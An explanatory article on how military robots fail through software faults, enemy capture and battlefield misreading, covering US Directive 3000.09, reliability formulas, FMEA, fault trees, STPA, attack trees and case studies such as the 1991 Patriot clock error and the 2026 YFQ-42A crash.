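# Failure modes of military robots: software faults, capture by an enemy and misreading the battlefield

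## What counts as a failure of a military robot

A military robot is a vehicle or weapon that has no crew aboard, senses its surroundings and acts on them. Flying drones are the most numerous kind. Others include tracked or wheeled ground vehicles that haul supplies, clear mines or carry guns; boats and small submarines; and stationary sentry guns that swivel to follow a target. These machines can do unintended harm if their software contains mistakes, if an enemy seizes them or their controls, or if the robot or its operator misreads a confused scene and mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Engineers have good methods for making machines dependable, but they developed them mostly for parts that break by chance. It is an open question how well those methods apply to software faults, capture and misreading the battlefield.

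Militaries use far more robots now than in the 2000s. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, cited news reports that the United States had sent over 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had dealt with 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. Ukraine now uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, of around 400 types, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The analysis also reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

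### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

Robots differ in how much they do without a person. The usual reference for these distinctions is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In its glossary, a remotely operated platform is one that a person actively controls from somewhere else. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track, identify and point out possible targets, and even time the shot, but it engages only what an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

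A weapon is semi-autonomous if its operator selects the specific targets or target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator specifies only a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, and the weapon searches for one itself, it is autonomous. Self-driving does not affect this classification, so a vehicle can steer itself across ten kilometres of country and still be a semi-autonomous weapon, provided a person picks the targets.

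People disagree about what the directive requires of that person. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The second reading is surely right, since a weapon that selects targets without further intervention cannot also require approval for each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

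Most robots in service are still far from full autonomy. CSIS describes the continuous link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats, and says a single small attack drone requires three to six people. It also calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" while saying that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a machine, which suggests that people use the word loosely.

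An invented example makes the definitions easier to test. The robot runs on tracks, carries supplies to forward positions and has a machine gun on top. A soldier drives it by radio, but it can drive itself if the link drops. Its camera software marks possible targets on the operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to fire. In the directive's terms, it is a remotely operated platform and a semi-autonomous weapon. All figures given for it are also invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

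### Faults, failures and safety

A fault is a defect in the robot, its software or its data that can cause a failure. A failure is an event in which the robot does not do what is required of it, or does what it must not do. A fault may exist for years before it causes a failure. Suppose the example robot's driving program contains an error that matters only if the link drops while the vehicle is reversing. The fault is present from the day the programmers install the software, but it may never cause a failure if the crew seldom reverses the vehicle.

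Reliability is the probability that the robot works as required for a stated time under stated conditions. A reliability figure is incomplete without those conditions, because a good result over six hours on dry farm tracks is weak evidence of how the robot will perform over six hours in mud, and weaker still for six hours under jamming.

For an armed robot, safety means freedom from *unintended* harm to its own side, civilians or property. Security means protection against people who deliberately interfere with the robot by stealing it, breaking into its software or feeding it false signals.

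None of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose the example robot is required to turn round and drive back along its own track when it loses its link, and it does so in every one of a thousand trials. The next time, a soldier has taken cover in the ruts, and the robot drives over him. Nothing has broken, and the robot is perfectly reliable by the written requirement. Running over a soldier is still a failure by definition, because the robot must not do it, but that definition helps the engineer only if somebody thought of this case and included it in the requirements.

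A robot that stops and locks its gun whenever any sensor reading is doubtful won't run anyone over, but it also won't deliver its ammunition. Soldiers then have to carry the ammunition forward themselves, perhaps under fire, so the danger shifts to them. A robot with excellent motors can still be insecure, because anyone who steals it can use them too.

### The definition in US policy

Directive 3000.09 applies only to armed systems, so it would cover the example robot but not the same vehicle without its gun. In it, the Department of Defense defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", and also includes a system's inability to perform as its designers intended. The word "perceived" extends the definition to a robot that works while its operator believes it does not. This makes sense for a weapon, because an operator who distrusts a working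 robot may switch it off halfway across a field.

The directive is chiefly meant to prevent unintended engagements, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage. Mistaken identity fits this wording poorly, because an operator who mistakes a farmer for a fighter and fires does, in a sense, intend to hit that man. The directive must be meant to cover such cases, since human error is first in its list of causes.

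They also define minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the mission still succeeds, not as "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The definition does not specify what level is acceptable.

The list of causes is open-ended. Most causes on it fall under software faults, capture (of the robot or of control over it) or misreading the battlefield, though some fit two of these categories.

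| Cause in the directive | Main group | What it could look like in the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Software coding errors | Software fault | The driving program halts when the link drops in reverse |
| Malfunctions | Software fault or broken part | The computer freezes, or a track motor seizes |
| Enemy cyber-attacks | Capture | An intruder sends driving commands over the radio |
| Infiltration of the supply chain | Capture | A radio arrives from the factory with a hidden way in |
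| Communications degradation | Capture | A hill blocks the signal and the robot stands alone in the open |
| Jamming | Capture | The enemy drowns the link in noise, then walks up to the vehicle |
| Spoofing | Capture or misreading | False satellite signals lead the robot to the wrong village |
| Decoys | Misreading | The software marks a plywood gun as a real one |
| Human error | Misreading | The operator takes a marked tractor for a confirmed target |
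| Faulty human-machine interaction | Misreading | The screen shows an old picture without any warning |
| Unanticipated battlefield situations | Misreading | Villagers run towards the robot to get away from shelling |
| Other enemy countermeasures or actions | Any of them | Soldiers throw a blanket over the camera and tow the robot away |

The seized motor belongs to none of the three groups. It is the kind of ordinary fault that reliability engineering developed to deal with. At least six of the twelve entries are deliberate enemy actions. Physical capture has no entry of its own and falls under "other enemy countermeasures or actions", although the directive elsewhere calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and mentions the risk of unauthorised parties interfering with a system.

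A single event can belong to more than one group. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their information labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS. The old database label was a fault that led to a misreading, but a programmer checking the code for bugs would have found nothing wrong.

Much of the list is older than the 2023 text. The causes of failure in the first version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared in November 2012, already included human error, software coding errors, cyber-attack and infiltration of industry. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, judged that the 2023 directive revised the original without radically changing it.

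On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which according to CSIS gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue another revision and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. By the start of December no report of a new version had appeared, though one may exist, and the 2023 definition is the latest public one. CSIS wants the update to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to many machines at once. If the Pentagon agreed, a fault in that software would clearly count as a weapon failure even if every drone it directed worked perfectly.

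In their 2008 introduction, Lin and colleagues list worries about both software faults and capture, including "serious malfunction and robots gone wild" and the "capturing and hacking of military robots that are then unleashed against us". They don't list misreading the battlefield. They even count perception among the robots' strengths, describing them as immune to fatigue, low morale and the perceptual difficulties of the "fog of war". Robots don't tire, but their cameras can still mistake plywood for steel, and by 2023 the Pentagon's list of causes of failure included both decoys and unanticipated situations.

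### Reliability as a number

To calculate a reliability, engineers often begin with the assumption of a constant failure rate: in each short stretch of time, a robot that still works has the same small chance of failing, however long it has already run. Write λ for that rate per hour. In a large fleet with no repairs, the number of working robots then shrinks at every moment in proportion to how many are left, which gives an exponential curve, R(t) = exp(−λt). R(t) is the probability that a robot is still working after t hours. The average time to failure on this curve is 1/λ. Engineers call it the mean time between failures, or MTBF, and so

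R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF).

Suppose the example robot has an MTBF of 50 hours and a mission of six hours. Its chance of completing the mission without a failure is R(6) = exp(−6/50) = exp(−0.12) = 0.89, so about one mission in nine has a failure. The chance that it runs for 50 hours without a failure is only exp(−1), or 0.37. If ten such robots set out and fail independently, the chance that all ten complete the mission without a failure is R(6)^10, or about 0.30. Raising R(6) to 0.99 would take an MTBF of nearly 600 hours, twelve times the original.

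The MTBF formula does not account for how much harm a failure causes. If the requirements cover both, a dead headlamp and a gun that fires by itself each count as one failure, so one robot may be far more dangerous than another with the same MTBF.

The assumption fits motors tolerably well. Motors fail because of dust, heat and load, which vary from hour to hour in ways nobody controls, so treating the moment of failure as chance is reasonable. The *constant* rate is more doubtful, since old motors fail more often than new ones. Engineers describe wear with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise with age. For a motor with the same average life of 50 hours and fairly marked wear (a Weibull shape parameter of 3), the probability of surviving a six-hour mission is 0.999 when the motor is new and 0.80 after 44 hours of running. The simple formula,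 which assumes a constant rate, gives 0.89 in both cases. In a large fleet where mechanics replace motors as they fail, old and new motors mix and the overall failure rate settles near a constant. This is one reason the simple formula works better for planning spare parts than for judging a particular vehicle.

Software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a faulty program generally fails in the same way each time, and chance enters only through the situations the robot meets. The MTBF for a software fault therefore depends on where the robot operates as well as on the program. In the earlier example, an error occurs when the link drops while the robot is reversing. On a training ground this might happen once in 500 hours, and the test team would report an MTBF of 500 hours for that fault. In a town full of jammers, the link might drop ten times an hour, and the same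 program might fail within a few hours.

Spare copies also protect less against software faults than against hardware faults. If a part has a 0.11 probability of failing during a mission, and an identical part that fails independently can take over, the probability that both fail is only about 0.01. Two copies of the same program given the same inputs fail together, so the probability stays at 0.11. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can affect a whole fleet that runs the same version.

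Failures caused by an enemy are not random. An enemy will try to make a robot fail when the mission depends on it most, and will reuse a method that works on one robot against the next. Five hundred hours of operation with a clear radio link therefore provide almost no evidence of how a robot will perform when someone first jams it. A second radio is a sound precaution against random breakdowns but may add little if one jammer covers both frequencies. A precaution can even create a vulnerability, since an enemy could find and use the switch that lets an owner disable a stolen robot. The Department of Defense therefore asks for confidence that weapons will function against "adaptive adversaries", which cannot be established by measuring the mean time between failures on a test range without enemy interference.

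Armies do keep statistics on enemy action. If a unit lost one robot in ten to jamming last month, its supply officer should use that figure when ordering replacements. But the figure depends on the enemy's equipment and habits as well as on the robot, and it may be out of date as soon as a better jammer reaches the front.

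## Listing what can go wrong before the robot is built

Engineers try to list a robot's hazards while it exists only on paper, because moving a relay on a drawing takes an afternoon and moving it in 500 finished robots means recalling all of them. They mostly use three methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from the parts and work out what happens when each one fails. In fault tree analysis, they start from one harm and work back to its causes. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed since 2004, they look for situations in which a command from a person or program is dangerous even though nothing is broken.

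### Working up from the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the design part by part and records in a table how each part can fail and how each failure would affect the whole robot. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes how the analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and chance of detection, and combines the scores into a "risk priority number". This number is usually the product of the three scores, each from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

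Suppose that the example robot has two interlocks on its gun. Each is a relay that closes the firing circuit only while the operator's fire command is arriving, so either one alone can stop a stray electrical signal from firing the gun. A few rows of the table might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track motor | Seizes | The robot stops in the open | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
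| Radio receiver | Goes dead | The robot turns round and drives back | 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Camera window | Mud covers it | The software misses people or marks the wrong ones | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| Firing relay | Contacts weld shut | Nothing yet, but only one interlock is left | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The seized motor and the welded relay both score 60. The seized motor delays an ammunition delivery, while the welded relay leaves only one other relay to stop electrical noise from setting off a burst of fire, so a sensible reader looks at the severity column before the product. The scales also vary between organisations. *Tailoring Failure Mode Effects Analysis* describes how engineers at the US Army's tank research centre added a scale of 1 to 5 for severity and likelihood so they could transfer their results to the Pentagon's risk ranking.

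FMEA makes the analyst think about every part. It is good at finding single parts whose failure disables the robot, and mechanics can use the table to decide what to inspect and which spares to carry. But the analyst normally considers one failure at a time, which is why the relay's row reads "nothing yet". *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) credits FMEA with rating severity and likelihood but not with dealing with several failures at once, and marks it as dependent on the analyst's own judgement. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) makes the more basic objection that FMEA suits parts that fail at random and at measured rates, and that software does not fail that way.

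For decades the usual American military guide to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) was MIL-STD-1629A, which engineers kept using long after its cancellation in 1998. On 1 January 2026 the engineering society SAE issued a replacement, SAE1025, which includes a separate kind of FMEA for software. Gaens (2026), in *ASQ RRD series webinar*, wrote that the new standard inherited some of the old one's flaws and introduced others.

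### Working down from one harm

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile for the US Air Force. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top, writes the events that could cause it underneath, and continues downwards until the causes are basic enough to stop. An OR gate means that any one of the events below is enough. An AND gate means that all of them must happen. Here is a small tree for the example robot:

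- **The gun fires at someone it should not** (A or B or C)
  - **A. It fires without a command** (both)
    - Interlock 1 fails
    - Interlock 2 fails
  - **B. The operator fires at the wrong person** (both)
    - The software marks a bystander as a target
    - The operator accepts the mark
  - **C. An enemy fires it** (both)
    - He gets into the radio link
    - The gun accepts his command as genuine

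We start with branch A and assume pessimistically that every mission produces at least one stray firing signal. Each interlock fails once in 1,000 missions. If the failures are independent, the chance that both interlocks fail on the same mission is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Two relays from the same factory, in the same damp box, are unlikely to be independent. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, calls the mechanism by which a shared cause reaches several items a "coupling factor". Here the cause might be water and the coupling factor the box. The usual way to include common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the de facto choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. Write p for the chance that one interlock fails and β for the share of its failures that also take out the other. Then

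P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the probability that both relays fail is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. That is about fifty times the one in a million for independent relays, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third relay of the same kind in the same box would hardly help, because in this model the shared cause disables all three and the figure stays at about 5 in 100,000. If the three relays failed independently, they would all fail together once in a billion missions. Moving one relay to a different box, or replacing it with a different kind of device, would help more than adding a third.

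The 5% is an assumption. In an example, ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* uses a β of 8%, estimated from past failures, for a pair of computer disks that overheat together. An unbuilt robot has no past failures, so its designers have to use a figure from similar equipment, and they should check how much the answer changes if that figure is wrong.

For branch B, suppose the software marks a bystander as a target on one mission in 50, and the operator accepts that mark one time in 100. The product is 0.0002. When the chances are this small, an OR gate is nearly a sum, so branches A and B together give about 0.00025, or one mission in 4,000. An analyst who forgot the shared cause would get about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Because misidentification dominates the total, the fifty-fold mistake in branch A changes it by only a quarter, and better relays would do little to reduce it.

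The least reliable number in the tree is the one-in-100 chance that the operator accepts a wrong mark. It depends on the operator checking the software independently, although both may be looking at the same picture through the same muddy window. If operators accept one wrong mark in five, the rate for branch B alone rises to one mission in 250.

A fault tree lets the analyst list the smallest combinations of failures that produce a harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Any single event that is enough to produce the harm deserves immediate attention. But the tree covers only one harm and the causes that somebody thought of. A separate harm, such as the robot running over a soldier, needs its own tree.

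### Unsafe commands from working parts

In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the analysis has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw who controls what. In the example robot, the operator commands the driving program and the gun controller, these command the tracks and the gun, and pictures and positions come back the other way. In the third step they take each command and look for situations in which it would be hazardous:

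- nobody gives the command when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these could come about.

Applied to the example robot, this turns up at least two dangers that have no row in the FMEA, because no part fails.

*The driving program gives the turn command while the gun is still acting on the last fire command.* Radio links often drop out for a moment, so the gun controller keeps obeying the last command for half a second. When the driving program loses the link, it immediately turns the vehicle round to go home. Both features are reasonable, but if the link drops during a burst, the hull swings while the gun is firing. At 40 degrees a second it turns 20 degrees before the gun stops, so at a range of 100 metres the last bullets land about 35 metres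 to one side. Both interlocks stay closed throughout, as their designers intended.

*The operator gives the command to fire while looking at a picture more than a second old.* The requirements allow a delay of 0.5 seconds for the camera software, 0.4 for the radio and 0.3 for the screen. If each uses its full allowance, the picture is 1.2 seconds old when the operator sees it. By then, someone running at four metres a second has moved almost five metres, and somebody else may be standing in the line of fire.

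An analyst could add either case to the fault tree, but only after thinking of it. STPA makes such cases easier to find because the analyst has to ask about the timing of every command. In a real example from the handbook, a navy pilot fired a dummy missile as planned, and the aircraft's software substituted a live one that was in a better position.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and independent evidence shows a smaller advantage. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on a different system each time. On average, STPA yielded 44% of all the software safety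 requirements that any group found, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA took longest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but it still found slightly more requirements per hour than FMEA.

This is only weak support for using STPA on software. There were only nine sessions, most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and requirements that every group missed were not counted. Experienced analysts may well be faster, but the time still matters because STPA produces a great deal of material. Twenty commands that can each go wrong in four ways give 80 questions, even before analysts consider different situations. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), an analysis of something like helicopter operations or self-driving vehicles can produce up to a few thousand requirements, and there is no established framework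 for prioritizing them. STPA also does not provide probabilities.

### Ranking the hazards

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard from 2012, is the basis for deciding which hazards in American weapons to deal with first. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the version with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as active. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the change mainly extended the standard to cover harm to civilians. The plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. A successor may follow, since DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard.

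The analyst gives each hazard a severity and a probability, then looks up the risk level in a table. The severity rating "catastrophic" includes any death, and the probability rating "improbable" generally means less than one in a million.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
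| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The probability levels refer to the whole life of a robot or a fleet, so it is easy to choose the wrong level from a rate per mission. A gun that fires by itself on one mission in a million may look close to "improbable". Suppose an army buys 1,000 example robots and sends each on 200 missions. With independent interlocks, it should expect 0.2 stray firings over the life of the fleet, which fits "remote" and makes the risk Serious. With 5% shared causes, it should expect about ten. The risk is then High, because ten firings fit "occasional", which is defined for a fleet as an event that will occur several times.

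The Department of Defense does not accept this method for software alone. In its view, working out the probability that a single software function fails is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". A new program has no history, and its failure rate depends on where the robot works, as the link that drops in reverse showed. Analysts therefore rate software by how severe the possible harm is and how much control the software has. The control categories run from 1, where the software acts on dangerous hardware and nobody can step in safely, to 5, where it has no effect on safety. The two ratings together determine how much checking the developers must do. At the top level, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth for safety. One level down, they may skip the code analysis.

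The example robot's driving program falls into category 1 when the link is down, even though the robot is only a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The target-marking software is harder to classify, but category 2, with the full set of checks, seems a better choice than category 3. Its developers might choose category 3 because an operator decides whether to fire, and this would let them skip analyzing the code. But category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards, and an operator who sees only what the software shows is hardly independent.

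If developers skip the required work on the most critical software, the programme has to record the risk as High, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. This rule is sensible, but it measures effort, and software can still contain a fatal error after every check. The checks are even weaker evidence of safety for software that learns from examples, such as the robot's camera software. Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E for such systems, but notes that a learned model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Reading the code therefore reveals little about when the model will mistake a farmer for a fighter.

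### When the cause is an enemy

Branch C of the fault tree still has no probability. Suppose the robot has a maintenance socket at the back, and anyone who plugs in a laptop there can fire the gun. The chance that a mechanic does this by accident might be one in a billion. An analyst who considers only accidents would cross it off, even though an enemy who learns of the socket would use it deliberately.

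The chances of accidents under an OR gate roughly add up, but an enemy chooses among the branches. If he has three ways in, with chances of success of 5%, 10% and 70%, he will probably try the last, so halving the other two makes almost no difference. Multiplying the chances under an AND gate also fails against an enemy. The one-in-a-million figure for the two interlocks does not apply if he sends a properly formed fire command, because both relays close as they should.

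Security engineers use attack trees, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. An attack tree looks like a fault tree, but the top is something the attacker wants and the branches are ways to get it. Instead of probabilities, the analyst often writes down what each step would cost him. Under an AND gate the costs add up, and under an OR gate the cheapest branch counts. Take the goal of making the example robot fire on its own side, with invented prices:

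- **Forge a radio command:** $5,000 for a stolen control unit and $40,000 to extract its keys, $45,000 in all.
- **Use the maintenance socket:** $2,000 to reach a parked robot at night and $1,000 for a laptop and cable, $3,000 in all.
- **Bribe a supplier's engineer:** $100,000.

The cheapest attack uses the socket and costs $3,000, while forging a radio command costs $45,000. If the designers improve the radio's encryption until forging a command costs half a million dollars, an attacker can still use the socket for $3,000. If they instead lock the socket so that using it costs $60,000, the cheapest attack becomes the forged command at $45,000. Analysts can use an attack tree to make this sort of comparison in money, hours, equipment or skill. They can measure some of the entries, for instance by paying a team to extract the keys and timing it.

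An attack tree does not measure how likely the enemy is to try an attack, and it omits any attack the analysts failed to imagine. Its prices also go out of date. The first forged command may cost $45,000, but if every robot uses the same keys, the next one costs almost nothing. Khlaaf notes that, according to several earlier studies, the scores commonly used to rank security threats are subjective, so precise probabilities of attack should be treated with suspicion. An estimate of one attack in 10,000 missions is usually a guess, whereas a success rate of seven in ten attempts can fairly summarize an exercise, although it describes the team that played the enemy.

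STPA also works fairly well for deliberate attacks, because a fire command at the wrong moment is dangerous whoever sends it. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) applies the same four-way search to an uncrewed reconnaissance flight, where a turn that lasts too long could stall the aircraft. The resulting list of unsafe commands gives designers good goals to put at the top of their attack trees.

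### Signs of a poor analysis

The quickest way to check whether a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) was useful is to ask what it changed. SAE (2026) describes the result of an FMEA as improved designs, "not forms or databases that are filled out". If the team finished its tables after the design was final, and no component or requirement changed as a result, the team probably wrote them only to satisfy the contract.

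A very small probability, such as one in a billion, is another warning sign, because it usually means that somebody multiplied the probabilities of several failures without accounting for shared causes. A software failure rate is just as doubtful if the analysis doesn't describe the situations it is based on. So is a decision to remove a branch for enemy action because it seemed improbable.

Reviewers of an STPA should look for unsafe commands listed without a situation, such as "the operator gives the fire command". Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe, so an entry like this doesn't help the designer. Reviewers should also check the remedies. If most of them are operator training or warning signs, the team has chosen the measures that the Department of Defense ranks as least effective and advises against using alone where the harm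 could be severe.

A good way to test the analysis is to ask soldiers who have used an earlier robot for the last ten things that went wrong. If several are missing from the analysis, it needs more work.

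## How software faults arise and the harm they have done

Software does not wear out: it fails when some situation brings out a mistake that was already there. These mistakes fall roughly into four classes:

- Arithmetic: the program rounds a number badly, or produces one too large for the space available.
- Requirements and settings: the program does what its authors intended, but they intended the wrong thing, or someone gave it a wrong value to work with.
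- Timing and interfaces: two programs each work alone, but one sends its messages too late, in the wrong order or in a form the other misreads.
- Modes: the machine is in one mode while its operator believes it is in another.

One accident can involve several of these, and early reports sometimes blame software for a mechanical failure.

### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base did not fire at it. Patriot is an automated air defence system with a crew, not a mobile robot, but its computer, like those of many military robots, had to track a moving object and predict where it would be next. The failure is unusually well documented, mainly in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting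 Office.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew started the computer. To predict a missile's position the program needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends (it begins 0.000110011001100), much as one third never ends in decimals. The computer worked with numbers 24 bits long and dropped the remaining digits. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, this made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so

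count = 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A third of a second mattered because of the "range gate". Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated the part of the sky where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside it. A clock error shifted this gate by the error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO gives these figures:

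| Hours since the computer started | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres, but the outcome would be the same. In Israeli data, the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours and 250% after 100 hours.

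The rounding error caused the failure only because programmers had left an improvement to the software unfinished, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992. A tracking program needs only the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. But while adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, and they inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole error of a third of a second.

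A constant failure rate would describe the Patriot fault badly, because the fault's effect grew the longer the system ran. It had almost no effect in the first hour, but after about 20 hours it would make any battery with the same software lose its target. An average over many short runs would have made the system look reliable. The designers also expected short runs, since they built Patriot to shoot at aircraft over Europe and to move on after a few hours.

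The Army had the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their own batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Officials assumed that other users did not run a battery for eight hours at a time, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

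Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting it every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20%. The battery might still have missed the Scud, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all. In 2003 Patriot batteries failed in the opposite way and shot down friendly aircraft.

Software can also fail when a number is too large for the space set aside to store it. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European space rocket, lost its guidance 37 seconds after ignition. According to the University of Toronto account, a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed was too large for the 16 bits meant to hold it, which can store numbers only up to 32,767. The rocket veered off course and exploded.

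### Wrong weights and settings

An autopilot can calculate correctly and still crash an aircraft if it uses the wrong weight. The speed an aircraft needs for take-off rises with the square root of its weight, so an autopilot that assumes 10% less than the true weight will attempt to lift off at a speed about 5% too low. The centre of gravity affects how far the nose moves when the control surfaces move. If the autopilot has the wrong position for it, its corrections will be too strong or too weak.

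On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from its maker's airport in the California desert. The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

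Neither the company nor the Air Force has explained how the miscalculation arose. Somebody may have loaded a wrong figure before the flight, which would make this a settings fault, or the program may have calculated a wrong figure from correct data, as happened at Dhahran. Aircraft of this type had been flying since August 2025, so either the fault occurs only under some condition that earlier flights had not met, or a later change introduced it.

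Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes the autopilot, which handles the basics of flying, from the separate "AI pilot" that other companies are developing to choose manoeuvres. The crash should therefore not be attributed to an AI pilot. An armed robot with excellent decision-making software still depends on ordinary control software such as this autopilot.

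Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response to the crash supported accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That is a fair defence of a crash that hurt nobody, but it would be stronger if the Air Force published what triggered the fault. Other autopilot designers have only a one-sentence description, which isn't enough to check their own software for the same fault.

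Small drones have settings problems too, and the details are easier to find because much of their software is open source. *RouthSearch* (2025) examines ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used autopilots. Each uses groups of three numbers to set how strongly the drone reacts to its present error, to the error it has built up over time and to how fast the error is changing. In one case, a user sets these to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4. Each number is within the range that ArduPilot's documentation allows, but together they make the drone unstable. A program that checks each number separately would miss such a combination. In another case, a user tells a drone with bad settings to brake. The autopilot aims for a speed of zero, but its corrections keep the drone moving, and the drone spins without stopping.

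### Drone boats that ran into trouble

Suppose the example robot's driving program sends speeds in kilometres an hour, but the track controller expects metres a second. An order to creep forward at 5 km/h would make the robot drive at 5 m/s, which is 18 km/h. Each program would pass its own tests, and the fault would appear only when somebody connected them. Robots are prone to such faults because different companies often make the vehicle, the radio and the driving software.

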